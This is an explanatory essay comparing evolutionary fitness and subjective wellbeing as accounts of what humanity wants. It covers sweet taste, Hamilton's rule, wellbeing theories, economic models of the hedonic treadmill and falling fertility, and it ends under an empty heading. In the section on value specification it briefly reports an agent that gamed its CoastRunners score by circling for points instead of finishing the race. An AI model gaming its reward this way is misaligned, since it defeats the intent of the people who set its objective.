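# Evolutionary fitness or subjective wellbeing as the basis for what humanity wants

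## Proximate goals, evolutionary function and wellbeing

People pursue food, love, status, children and contentment. Natural selection shaped those pursuits because ancestors who had them left more descendants than those who lacked them. A theory of what humanity wants could therefore start from the goals people feel, from the reproductive function that explains why they have those goals, or from what people would endorse after reflection. These starting points often agree, so their differences are easy to miss, but they lead to different conclusions even about something as ordinary as a taste for sugar.

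### Two explanations of a sweet tooth

A child eats a spoonful of honey because it tastes good. Sugars touch receptor cells in the mouth, the cells convert a chemical signal into an electrical one, and the brain registers a sweetness that most people find pleasant. People don't have to learn to like sweetness. Reed and McDaniel report in *The Human Sweet Tooth* (2006) that babies' faces show enjoyment of sweet things from birth. People differ in how much sweetness they enjoy. Some like a sugar solution more as it gets stronger, but only up to a moderate concentration, while others keep liking it more as it gets sweeter.

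A different explanation addresses why sweetness is pleasant at all. Sugar carries calories, and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous, so Reed and McDaniel treat the taste as a signal of both energy and safety. (Antifreeze is sweet and poisonous, but humans introduced it only recently.) Ancestors who liked the taste ate more of what kept them alive and left more descendants. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* adds that the liking is urgent because ripe fruit spoils and somebody else may eat it first.

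Explanations of this second sort are easy to invent, but comparing species offers some check on them. Cats live on meat and show no interest in sugar, although their sense of taste is otherwise fairly normal. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traces this indifference to one of the two genes needed to make the mammalian sweet receptor. In cats that gene lacks a stretch of 247 DNA letters and contains several premature stop signals, and the team found the same deletion in six more domestic cats, a tiger and a cheetah. They read the accumulated mutations as a sign that selection no longer maintains the gene, as one would expect if a taste for sugar does nothing for an animal that eats none. The fit is imperfect, because *A Matter of Taste* notes that the Canadian otter and the ferret also eat meat but have kept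 an intact version. Li and colleagues also think the loss of the gene very likely played an important part in making cats carnivorous, so the diet may not have come first.

Biologists call the explanation from taste *proximate* and the explanation from ancestry *ultimate*. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, illustrated the distinction by asking why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that passed over that day. The ultimate causes were that a warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that over thousands of generations its species had acquired a genetic make-up that responds to such cues. A screech owl nesting next to the warbler lacked that make-up and stayed where it was.

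Mayr held that a full understanding needs both kinds of cause, and that many heated arguments in biology arose because people were answering different questions. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb countered that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland makes their legs grow at any time, even when they are far too young to live on land. Both explanations can be true. Some biologists now think such a sharp split holds their field back, but it remains very useful for sorting out claims about human motives.

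Mayr's term "ultimate" can mislead because it suggests a final aim or the most important explanation. "Distal", meaning remote, has the same sense here and avoids some of that confusion. A *proximate goal* is what a person feels moved to seek or avoid, such as sweetness, affection or relief from pain. A *distal function* is the effect on reproduction that explains why selection favoured the motive, and it need not be anyone's aim. Mayr wrote, "The development or behavior of an individual is purposive, natural selection is definitely not." A migrating bird, for example, acts purposefully because it follows an inherited program, though the history that produced the program had no purpose.

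Two years after Mayr, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed a finer division. He asked of any behaviour what mechanism causes it, how it develops over a lifetime, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. For sweetness, the mechanism is the receptor and the pleasure. In development, newborns smile at sweetness, and the liking for very strong sweetness fades in adolescence, for reasons that Reed and McDaniel leave open. The survival value is energy and safety, and the evolutionary history includes the loss of the receptor in cats. Taborsky (2014) argues that biologists have partly misunderstood the purpose of Tinbergen's scheme, and notes that Tinbergen himself found something illogical in it. Mayr's coarser division is enough for most of what follows, with mechanism and development counted as proximate, and survival value and evolutionary history as distal.

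Refined sugar, and later sugar substitutes, separated the goal of tasting something sweet from the evolutionary function of that goal. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. When the environment changes, the trait can persist after its old benefit disappears, which biologists call *mismatch*. People act on their adaptations without thinking about descendants, so a liking for sweetness that was useful when sweet food was scarce still guides what they choose in a supermarket. In the United Kingdom, fewer than one in ten children and one in five adults meet the recommendation on free sugars, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* describes calorie-free sweeteners as separating sweetness from calories altogether. Someone who drinks a diet cola gets the taste she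 wanted without the energy that once made liking sweetness useful.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

"Leaving more descendants" only loosely describes what selection favours, because a gene can also spread when its carrier helps relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. Hamilton (1964) modelled this mathematically in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* and called the resulting quantity *inclusive fitness*, usually shortened to "fitness". It is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives, weighted by relatedness.

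The best-known result of that work is Hamilton's rule. Natural selection favours a cooperative behaviour if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit in fitness to the recipient, *c* is the cost in fitness to the actor, and *r* is the relatedness between them (Allen, 2025, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*). For full siblings, *r* is 0.5. Suppose a woman helps her brother, and as a result she has one fewer child (*c* = 1) and he raises three more (*b* = 3). Then *rb* = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so selection favours the help. If he were a half-brother, with *r* = 0.25, *rb* would be 0.75 and selection would work against it. For full siblings, the cost must be less than half the benefit, which is how *Extraordinary siblings* states the rule when it models brothers.

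This works because a rare gene that inclines its carrier to make such sacrifices gains more copies than it loses. Each of the woman's own children would inherit the gene with probability one half, so forgoing one child loses half a copy on average. Her brother carries it with probability one half, and if he does, each of his children inherits it with probability one half, so each extra niece or nephew adds a quarter of a copy. Three of them add three quarters, so the ratio of gain to loss is again 1.5 to 1.

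Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness, quoted in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, starts with the individual's own adult offspring, removes whatever is due to the help or harm of others, and then adds the individual's effects on others. Counting all the children of a person's relatives, even suitably discounted, is wrong because it credits that person with births she had nothing to do with. If a woman's help raises her brother's number of children from two to five, only the three extra children count toward her inclusive fitness.

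Researchers have long disputed how widely Hamilton's rule holds. The arithmetic above assumes that costs and benefits add up, but in many real interactions they do not. Two helpers together may achieve far more, or less, than twice what one achieves. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, Van Veelen (2025) proposes a version meant to cover the many ways fitness can depend on one's own behaviour and on that of others. The dispute concerns the form of the mathematics and does not challenge the more basic idea that effects on relatives can count.

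In his summary, Hamilton expected selection to shape behavior in species that fit his model so that each animal "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". "Appears" is the right word, because the sister in the example may simply love her brother and have no view about genes.

### Subjective wellbeing and theories of the good life

The most obvious alternative to fitness is *subjective wellbeing*, which is how good a person's life feels and seems to them. Researchers measure it by asking people about it. Some questions concern emotion. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments in the day to report how happy, anxious or bored they are. In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Other questions ask people to judge their life as a whole. The Cantril ladder has them imagine a ladder numbered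 from 0 to 10, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say where they stand. The Satisfaction With Life Scale asks how far they agree with five statements, including one that their life is close to their ideal.

People's day-to-day feelings can differ from how they judge their lives overall. The parent of a newborn may report exhausted, irritable days and still rate her life near the top of a life-evaluation scale. So "people want subjective wellbeing" could mean that they want pleasant hours or that they want a life they judge to be going well.

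Whether a good score means a good life depends on what wellbeing is. On one theory, wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain, and reports of emotion come close to measuring it directly. On another, a life goes well when the person's desires come true. This can differ from feeling good, because many desires are about things the person will never experience, such as a father's desire for his children to flourish after his death. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that the most widespread accounts of wellbeing are broad ones of this kind, and mentions health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth.

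An example from Gabriel's discussion of rationality shows how the three theories differ. A man spends his life counting the blades of grass in a field, at the expense of his health and friendships. If he enjoys it, nothing is wrong with his life according to the pleasure theory. If it bores him but is what he most wants to do, his life can still be good according to the desire theory. By an objective list of the sort Gabriel describes, his life is poor in either case.

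Gabriel also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's worry that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation and come to want less. Gabriel applies this to preferences, but it also applies to satisfaction scores. Someone who has stopped hoping for much may put herself on the seventh rung in circumstances where another person would choose the third. Defenders of subjective measures can reply that nobody else is better placed to say how her life is going. That reply seems strong when the question is how her life feels, but weaker when it is whether her life is going well, and much of the disagreement between the theories is about the difference between those two questions.

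### What "what humanity wants" can mean

The phrase "what humanity wants" has at least three readings. It can mean whatever motivates people, the evolutionary function of their motives, or what they would endorse if they thought carefully and knew the relevant facts. The woman with the diet cola wants something different on each reading. On the motivational reading, she wants sweetness. On the functional reading, she wants energy and safe food, because her craving evolved to help her find them. On the reflective reading, she may want sweetness without calories, or she may want not to crave sweet things at all.

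The argument between fitness and wellbeing depends on how "what humanity wants" is read. If it means what motivates people, then "people want to spread their genes" is a psychological claim that could turn out false, and we can test it by looking at what people do when they have the chance to leave more descendants. The claim that people want to feel good can be tested in a similar way. It could also turn out false, since parents lose sleep over their children and ambitious people make themselves miserable for status.

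The evolutionary function of motives is, almost by definition, to promote fitness, and pleasure is one of the means. But "function" here only describes a history of differential reproduction. If Mayr is right that this history had no purpose, it is unclear why anyone should try to follow its direction. Someone who says that people *really* want to spread their genes without knowing it mistakes a fact about function for one about motivation.

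If "what humanity wants" means what people would want on reflection, then how their desires evolved is one more thing for them to take into account. Two people can agree on every fact about how parental love evolved and still disagree about whether having more descendants is worth anything in itself. Neither birth records nor surveys could on their own settle this disagreement about value, though they could show what people have so far been willing to give up. In much of the debate, the two sides are answering different questions.

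The literature contains four candidate answers. The first is *fitness*, or success in passing on genes, directly or through kin. The second is *subjective wellbeing*, or how people's lives feel and seem to them. The third is *the evolved motives themselves*, each wanted in its own right, whether or not following it leads to happiness or children. This differs from the wellbeing answer because a man who nurses his dying mother is usually not trying to improve his mood, and he might refuse a drug that would let him feel fine about leaving her. But spite and envy may be evolved motives too. The fourth answer, *reflectively endorsed preferences*, offers a way to filter them. An ambitious version that some have proposed as a target for AI is extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wish to be. Gabriel doubts that better information and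 clearer reasoning about means would filter out much. Following David Hume, he notes that both are compatible with any ends, including cruel ones, so a reflective standard must either require something more or accept whatever ends result.

Most purposes don't require a choice among these answers, but one that does is value specification, the task of stating what an AI system should aim at in a form that captures what people want. A system that optimises hard for the wrong target can do damage even if the target is nearly right. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. He also describes an artificial agent that was trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly, collecting points, without ever finishing the race. His survey of possible targets includes instructions,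 intentions, revealed and informed preferences, wellbeing and moral values, but not fitness. Having a machine infer the target by watching people does not avoid the choice, because any observed behaviour is the best course of action under many different goals. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this difficulty degeneracy. A system that watched a woman buy diet cola every day could conclude that she wants sweetness, caffeine, fewer calories, or to be the kind of person who does not drink sugar, and it would recommend something different in each case if the shop ran out.

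## Why natural selection built feelings and drives instead of a wish for fitness

Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, yet people evolved a range of feelings and drives rather than a general desire to spread their genes. They eat sugar when they don't need the energy, and they drink diet cola, which provides almost none. A creature that wanted to spread its genes and worked out how to do it would have no reason to do either. The reasons people evolved this way matter to the choice between fitness and wellbeing, because they help to show whether human motives diverged from fitness only when the modern world changed people's surroundings, or whether they partly differed from the start.

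### Organisms as executers of adaptations

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in a 1992 chapter, "The Psychological Foundations of Culture", that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An animal's inherited adaptations determine how it responds to its circumstances, and it cannot check whether the response still helps it reproduce.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, took up the claim in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) and applied it to the taste bud. He separates four things that talk of a taste bud's "purpose" runs together. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and reproduced. Its shape is a molecular sensor, connected to circuitry that makes the organism want more food like the last mouthful. Its consequence, in a rich country today, may be that a person plans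 to get chocolate, eats it, gains weight, has fewer dates and leaves fewer children. Its meaning is up to the eater. (Yudkowsky likes chocolate and would accept a redesign of either the chocolate or his own biochemistry to make it less harmful.)

Only the shape is in the taste bud. The ancestors who passed it on are dead, and the consequences of eating something today come too late to have caused it. In the same way, a screwdriver made for cross-head screws keeps its shape when somebody tries it on a slotted one. The last links in the chocolate story are guesswork, since Yudkowsky gives no evidence that eating chocolate leaves anyone with fewer descendants. But the argument doesn't depend on them, because diet cola provides the taste without its old benefit.

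That explains why old motives survive in new conditions, but not why the motives were for sugar and sex in the first place. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could in principle care about nothing except inclusive fitness. It would eat without feeling hunger, because it would know that starving creatures leave no descendants. It would not need curiosity either, if it knew that ancestors who investigated their surroundings had done well.

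Yudkowsky argues that humans have "a thousand shards of desire" instead of a single wish for fitness because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. Those animals could not foresee that eating fatty food in autumn would let them survive the winter and mate in spring, but they could find the food delicious and learn where to get more. Selection therefore favoured rewards that came soon after a behaviour and that, over many generations, correlated with reproduction. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. This took a much smaller change than replacing the whole system with one abstract goal, and nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century.

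Human behavioural ecologists nevertheless model people as if they maximised fitness. Sterelny's *From fitness to utility* describes how they take a puzzling custom, such as a food taboo that looks wasteful, and try to show that it follows from good adaptive decisions, given people's options and the drawbacks of each. This contradicts Tooby and Cosmides less than it seems to, because a model, as Sterelny explains it, accurately describes an imaginary system and is useful if real people resemble that system in the respects that matter. A hunter who loves his children and enjoys meat may behave much like an imaginary hunter who tries to have as many descendants as possible. Sterelny also suggests that fitness models suit the small foraging groups of the distant past, while economists' models of people pursuing their own material interests suit the large, stratified societies that came later.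 If he is right, people today behave less like fitness maximisers than their ancestors did.

### Whether fitness is the target of selection

Tooby and Cosmides deny that organisms aim at fitness. Kaj Sotala, who has written about evolution in debates over AI, goes further and denies that selection does, even in the loose sense in which people say it "optimises" for something. On his account, selection favours particular traits in particular places, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. For example, some bacteria produce a toxin and its antidote. In some conditions selection favours bacteria that make both, and in others it favours bacteria that make neither, because making them uses energy. Sotala contrasts this with a program learning to play the board game Go, which always earns its reward for winning, however much its tactics change. The bacteria are more like a player who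 earns a reward for winning at one time and for losing at another.

If that is right, people never had an evolved goal of fitness to stray from. They have many motives, including a direct wish for children, which most people still have and which competes with the others.

The objection to Sotala is that survival and reproduction still best describe what selection favours. A moth population becomes darker or paler depending on which colour helps moths survive and reproduce. "Survival and reproduction" covers both changes and would help predict the next one. Colour would be the better description if a breeder picked a colour at random and let only moths of that colour breed, because the breeder's choice would then determine which moths had offspring. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour helps a moth have offspring, and the population's colour changes as a result.

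The objection seems correct as a description, but a good short description of what selection favours need not correspond to anything inside the organism. An animal can inherit a rule such as "grow a long coat in the cold and a short one in the heat". In principle, one could write out fitness as an enormous list of such rules, covering every environment. No animal could carry the list, and a brain that calculated the answers instead would need far more energy and space than, say, a dragonfly has available. Selection therefore has to work with creatures that know very little, which raises the question of what they would have to enjoy in order to leave many descendants.

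### Why imperfect knowledge makes it better to enjoy food

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) answer this question with a model of a single decision. A creature can accept or decline an option, such as a chance to eat. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it declines. It cannot see these probabilities, but it receives a noisy signal about each. It turns both signals into estimates using the same rule, regardless of how reliable each signal is.

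Success gives the creature a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. Eating adds *y*, whatever happens afterwards, so *y* is how much the creature enjoys food for its own sake. The true difference, *p* − *q*, is Δ, and the creature's estimate of it is δ. The creature eats whenever *y* + δ is greater than 0. If *y* is zero, it cares only about success and eats only when it believes eating will help.

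Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the fittest value of *y* satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

This means that when the creature is exactly undecided, eating and declining should on average be equally good for it. If eating is better on those occasions, a creature that likes food slightly more will do better, and selection will raise *y* until the advantage disappears. A creature that weighs its evidence perfectly is undecided only when the options are equal on average, so its best *y* is zero. It will still make mistakes when its evidence is limited, but a taste for food would not reduce them. Its fittest motive is therefore a pure wish for descendants, whereas nearly any creature that weighs evidence imperfectly does better with some pleasure or displeasure in the act itself.

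In one of the paper's examples, the chance of success from eating is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the creature sees it exactly. Declining always succeeds one time in three, but the creature's signal about declining is just a random number between 0 and 1. When the creature estimates the difference at *t*, the true difference averages 1/6 + *t*/2. That equals zero when *t* is −1/3, so the best *y* is 1/3, and the creature should eat even when it believes that eating will reduce its chance of success, as long as the reduction is less than 1/3. A creature that cares only about success succeeds 50% of the time. One that also enjoys eating by this amount succeeds about 52.5% of the time, which closes a little under half of the gap to the 55.6% it would achieve if it knew the true odds.

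Selection can change a creature's tastes much more easily than it can improve its knowledge. A mutation that makes carrots taste slightly better is a small change, whereas innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require a great many changes at once. An individual also cannot easily learn such things from experience, because it has too few children to learn from. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) imagine an option A that produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and an option B with those odds reversed. An individual who tries each once, keeps whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on A only two times in three. An individual born with a taste for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average, against 14/9 for the experimenter. If both kinds reproduced asexually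 at those rates, starting from equal numbers, the first would be about twice as numerous after ten generations.

The model doesn't imply that things are more pleasant the more they contribute to fitness, because *y* corrects a mistake. A creature that likes sex and knows what leads to it needs no separate pleasure in courtship, however important courtship is. Samuelson and Swinkels apply the same reasoning to blinking, where the urge quickly becomes irresistible, probably because people rarely have a reliable reason not to blink. The strength of a desire is therefore a poor guide even to how much its object mattered to ancestral reproduction, and it would be hard to derive a ranking of human values from it.

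### Happiness as a gauge with a limited range

People get used to almost everything, even though a taste for food, for example, need not fade as food becomes plentiful. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) explain this habituation by treating happiness as a measuring instrument for comparing possible actions. A 2005 draft of the article uses the example of a forager deciding where to look for fruit. What she brings home depends partly on her choice and partly on luck. She then feels some amount of happiness, and she chooses between places by comparing how happy she expects each to make her.

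A finite brain can produce only so much reward, so her happiness has a floor and a ceiling, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1. She also cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than a small amount, so she picks at random among those that seem as good as the best. Neither limit would do much harm alone. Without a floor and ceiling, happiness could rise so steeply with the harvest that she would notice even a tiny difference in harvest. And if she could detect every difference in happiness, almost any scale that rose with the harvest would lead her to the best choice. With both limits, how well she chooses depends on where happiness rises steeply with the harvest.

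Suppose a forager's happiness rises evenly from 0 for no calories to 1 for 1,000 calories, so each extra calorie adds 0.001. If the smallest change in happiness she can detect is 0.01, she will miss any difference smaller than 10 calories. Now suppose that everything she could gather today yields between 95 and 105 calories, and that her happiness rises from 0 to 1 over just that range. Each extra calorie now adds 0.1, which she easily notices. But 300 calories would feel no better than 105. If she moved to a valley where even a poor tree yielded 500, every tree would give her a happiness of 1 until her scale shifted upwards.

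Rayo and Becker show that the fittest scale is an extreme version of the narrow one. Luck means that both the best choice and a slightly worse one can lead to a large or small harvest. Harvests above a certain size are more likely to have come from the best choice, and those below it from the worse one. Full happiness above that size and none below it makes the two choices feel as different as possible. As the smallest detectable difference shrinks towards zero, the dividing size approaches the average harvest from the best choice. Real feelings don't jump between two values, and the model produces a smoother, S-shaped curve if very high and very low happiness burden the body.

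The dividing point has to move whenever the forager's prospects change. In the simplest case, where each day's prospects carry over from the day before, the best dividing point is yesterday's harvest. She is happy when she beats it and unhappy when she doesn't. Because she already makes the best choice every day, only luck determines whether she beats yesterday's harvest, so her expected happiness is the same after a run of good harvests as after a run of bad ones.

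Other people's harvests enter the calculation because they reflect shared conditions such as the weather. Rayo and Becker combine the two comparisons by setting the benchmark at the forager's own last harvest, plus the others' average now, minus the others' average last time. Suppose she gathers 10 kilograms every day, while her neighbours' average rises from 8 to 12 and stays there. On the day of the rise her benchmark is 10 + 12 − 8 = 14, so she is disappointed with her 10 kilograms. The next day it is 10 + 12 − 12 = 10, which her harvest matches, although her neighbours still gather more. In this model people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own.

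Rayo and Becker's mathematics describes a finished design but doesn't explain how a brain could move the benchmark. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) criticises them for this omission and for their restrictive assumptions, and proposes a simple mechanism in which happiness goes up one step at each of several thresholds. Whenever an outcome falls between two thresholds, those thresholds move slightly closer together. Thresholds therefore gather where outcomes are common, until an outcome is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps. With three thresholds, a person's happiness would eventually be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 equally often, and would average one half whether she was choosing between poor meals or between lavish ones. Psychologists and economists call this return to a usual level the *hedonic treadmill*.

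Two quite different sets of assumptions lead to much the same hedonic treadmill, so the result is less likely to depend on the details of either. But these economists all knew already that people get used to things, and they built their models to explain it. The models' fit with that fact is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction of something new would be.

### Striving and the uses of bad feelings

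If these models are roughly right, selection favours striving over lasting contentment. If a forager stayed as delighted as she could be with last year's harvest, her feelings could not rise any further to help her tell a good tree from a better one. The same mechanism limits misery, because feelings stuck at their lowest would be equally useless for comparing options. Rayo and Becker mention that people get used to physical handicaps as well as to expensive ways of life.

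A person who understood the treadmill, and knew that tomorrow's happiness depends on beating today's harvest, could take today off to enjoy tomorrow more. Rayo and Becker recognise this possibility and note that people commonly underestimate how far they will adapt. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that such errors may have been useful. People choose according to how good they expect outcomes to feel, and they routinely expect too much. When feelings adjust to past experience, foreseeing the adjustment can distort decisions about the future, and a gap between expected and actual enjoyment reduces the distortion.

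Samuelson and Swinkels's model gives another reason for unpleasant feelings. A hunter can judge the danger of today's hunt fairly well from the weather and the tracks. He has much worse information about whether he can afford to skip a meal, since famine can follow many years of plenty. If he enjoyed steak a great deal, he would refuse fewer steaks but would also go on too many dangerous hunts. He is fitter if he enjoys steak moderately and feels bad about refusing one in front of him. In one of their numerical examples, the fittest design gives a pleasure of 1/8 for taking an option and a penalty of 1/4 for refusing it when it is in plain view. The penalty resembles temptation. A dieter who knows she will resist the steak may still avoid the restaurant, because sitting near it and resisting is unpleasant.

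Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this conflict would have troubled the hunter even in the environment where the hunter evolved. A mismatch with modern life is therefore only one reason why feelings and fitness diverge. Even a creature perfectly adapted to its surroundings can be fitter for having feelings that it would be glad to lose.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has argued that bad feelings, including anxiety, low mood and physical pain, exist because they helped people in certain situations. He holds that false alarms are to be expected when missing a danger does far more harm than a needless fright. Suppose running away reduces an animal's fitness by one unit, and staying put reduces it by 100 if a predator is there. The animal is then better off running whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 100. Near that threshold, about 99 alarms in 100 will be false, and the animal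 is still better off for having them.

Fears also differ in whether experience can correct them. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where a snake kills one visitor in 1,000 and the other 999 notice nothing, and a mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly, but people fear snakes far more. Someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe will probably get sick and stop eating it, but someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning until the bite. Fear is most useful where people cannot safely discover their mistakes. This may also explain why fear of a particular snake often persists after someone has explained that it is harmless.

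### Whether happiness signals a good fit with human nature

Ruut Veenhoven, who directs the World Database of Happiness, sees a closer connection between happiness and human nature. In an exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he proposed that a society's average happiness indicates how well that society suits the kind of creature people are. (The philosopher Herbert Spencer had already connected pleasure with survival in the nineteenth century.)

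In *The Artificiality of Happiness*, Will Wilkinson, the magazine's managing editor, agrees that feelings evolved to guide behaviour and thinks that surveys of life satisfaction contain real information. But he cites Rayo and Becker to argue that natural selection doesn't favour keeping people happy, so long as they go on doing what spreads their genes. People need not even get the pleasure if they reliably expect it. For example, he suggests that people tend to think a large family will be deeply satisfying, even if the gains in happiness stop after the first child. He also suggests that a society's birth rate may be a better sign of whether it fits our evolved nature. Many of the happiest societies have too few births to replace their populations.

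Wilkinson thinks people get happiness by exploiting human nature, much as a bodybuilder exploits the body's tendency to grow muscle to build a physique that natural selection never favoured. People take satisfaction in tennis and novel-writing, for example, though nobody evolved to do either. On this view, a happy society is good at drawing happiness out of people, which is different from being well suited to their nature.

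Veenhoven argues in *Happiness as a Signal of Good Fit with Human Nature* that signs of a good fit include long life, physical growth and the survival of the species, which need not involve high birth rates. For animals that can choose, how they feel is another sign, and it guides them towards surroundings that suit them and away from those that don't. Natural selection may not favour keeping people happy, but it does favour feelings that steer them to what he calls "the right ponds". Humans later acquired the ability to reason about their lives on top of this older system, but feelings still dominate when they judge how their lives are going. He thinks modern Western societies suit people rather well because they meet basic needs better than ever and offer plenty of challenge and variety.

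Much of the disagreement is about what "fit" means. Rich and happy societies fit human nature badly if we measure fit by births, but well if we measure it by health and long life. Veenhoven's position is reasonable if he means health, but then happiness is evidence of thriving bodies and minds and tells us little about reproduction.

The hedonic treadmill is a more serious difficulty for Veenhoven. If people adapted completely to their circumstances, average happiness would be the same in every lasting environment and could not show how well any of them suits human nature. Robson and colleagues conclude that adaptation is a reason to reconsider national measures of happiness. But Veenhoven reported that average happiness had risen over 30 years in the United States and the European Union, and that Denmark was the happiest country on record. If those differences are real and lasting, adaptation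 must be incomplete, and average happiness partly reflects living conditions. It could still show only which conditions produce happiness, as Wilkinson believes, and not which conditions suit human nature in any further sense.

The two also differ over the mismatch between evolved human nature and modern life. Wilkinson rejects the idea that people must be miserable because San Diego is so unlike the savanna, arguing that humans evolved the capacity to learn customs and attitudes from earlier generations, which allows them to feel at home in very different places. Veenhoven likewise thinks that modern conditions can suit a nature formed among hunter-gatherers.

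A changed environment can stop a motive from serving its old function, and it can make people less happy, but it need not do both. Contraception breaks the old connection between sexual desire and reproduction by letting couples enjoy sex without conceiving, and many of them are happier for it. Old motives can also lead to new behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death are all ancient, but nobody could set out to eradicate smallpox before people had some idea of how to prevent it. The people who no longer catch the disease have no reason to think those motives have gone wrong.

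### Using the models to decide what matters

These models explain well why our motives don't always serve our fitness, but they don't show which of the two is more important. Each begins with a quantity that selection maximises and treats feelings as a means to it, because the economists wanted to explain how certain feelings spread. Rayo and Becker borrow much of their mathematics from the theory of bonuses, which deals with how an employer should reward workers whose effort he cannot observe. An employer who wanted as much fruit as possible might set his pickers' bonus at the same point at which the forager's happiness begins. Studying the mathematics would help a picker understand her bonus, but it would not give her a reason to care about the employer's profits.

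Samuelson and Swinkels suggest treating a strong feeling as evidence about what worked for our ancestors. A pregnant woman who craves a certain food has some reason to think it is good for the baby, even if nobody can say why. An urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter deserves much less trust, because the risk of starvation has changed. A person can also understand what an urge was for and not want that result. Samuelson and Swinkels note that the pleasure of sex doesn't show that sex is good for you. Their advice helps people who already know what they want, and it is equally useful whether they want descendants or a quiet life.

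Happiness can be more than a means to fitness, even if it evolved as one. The pain of a burn evolved as a warning, but a burn still hurts when the warning is useless. Someone who believes that wellbeing is what matters can accept all of Rayo and Becker's proof and regard the hedonic treadmill as bad luck. She would then have good reason to follow Wilkinson's suggestion and look for experiences that people get used to more slowly. Someone who cared only about fitness could accept the same proof and hope that this search fails.

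## Births, descendants and population as evidence of what people pursue

As people have grown richer, most have had smaller families and used contraception to have fewer children, not just to time births well. If they mainly wanted descendants, they would have spent their new wealth on larger families. At 2024 birth rates, a woman would have 2.25 children on average worldwide, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition.

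### Smaller families, and the families people say they want

Geruso and Spears (2026) point out in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that women worldwide had about 5 children on average in 1950. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where the average is below two. Annual birth rates can fall just because women are having children later, so Geruso and Spears also look at how many children women born in the same years end up having. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. More women have no children, and mothers have fewer. Policies that encourage births can raise annual birth rates a good deal while barely changing how many children women have over their lives.

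The world's fertility rate may already have fallen below replacement level, the rate that keeps a population steady. Demographers often put replacement level at 2.1 births per woman, but Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate 2.20 for the world today, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. The UN expected 2.23 births per woman in 2026. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the two economists calculate at most 2.19, using newer birth registrations from countries such as Egypt and Mexico. They acknowledge that such a small difference could be measurement error, and they care more about the direction of the trend.

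Their findings complicate the idea that people have fewer children because they have become rich. Most of the recent drop has come from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Thailand's fertility rate was 0.87 in 2025 and Colombia's was 1.01. None of the usual explanations fits the whole pattern, so Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easier. Small changes of plan then have large effects. For example, if half the women in a generation stop one child sooner, the average drops from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman.

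Some people have fewer children than they would like. UNFPA (2025), the UN's population agency, argues that economic and social barriers are stopping people who have not rejected parenthood from having the children they want. Its survey with the polling company YouGov covered 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Among those of reproductive age, 11% expected to have fewer children than they wanted and 7% expected to have more (People's Archive of Rural India, *State of World Population 2025*, 2025). Economic barriers were the most common reason, at 39% (UN News, 2025).

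Removing the barriers would help many people, but they still wouldn't be maximising fitness, because they most often wanted two children. If everyone in the first group had one more child than they now expect, and everyone in the second had one fewer, the average would rise by only 0.04 children. The real gaps may be larger than one child, and people who answer "two" may already have allowed for what they can afford. Even so, hardly anyone seems to be trying to have as many children as possible.

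### Status, mating and children

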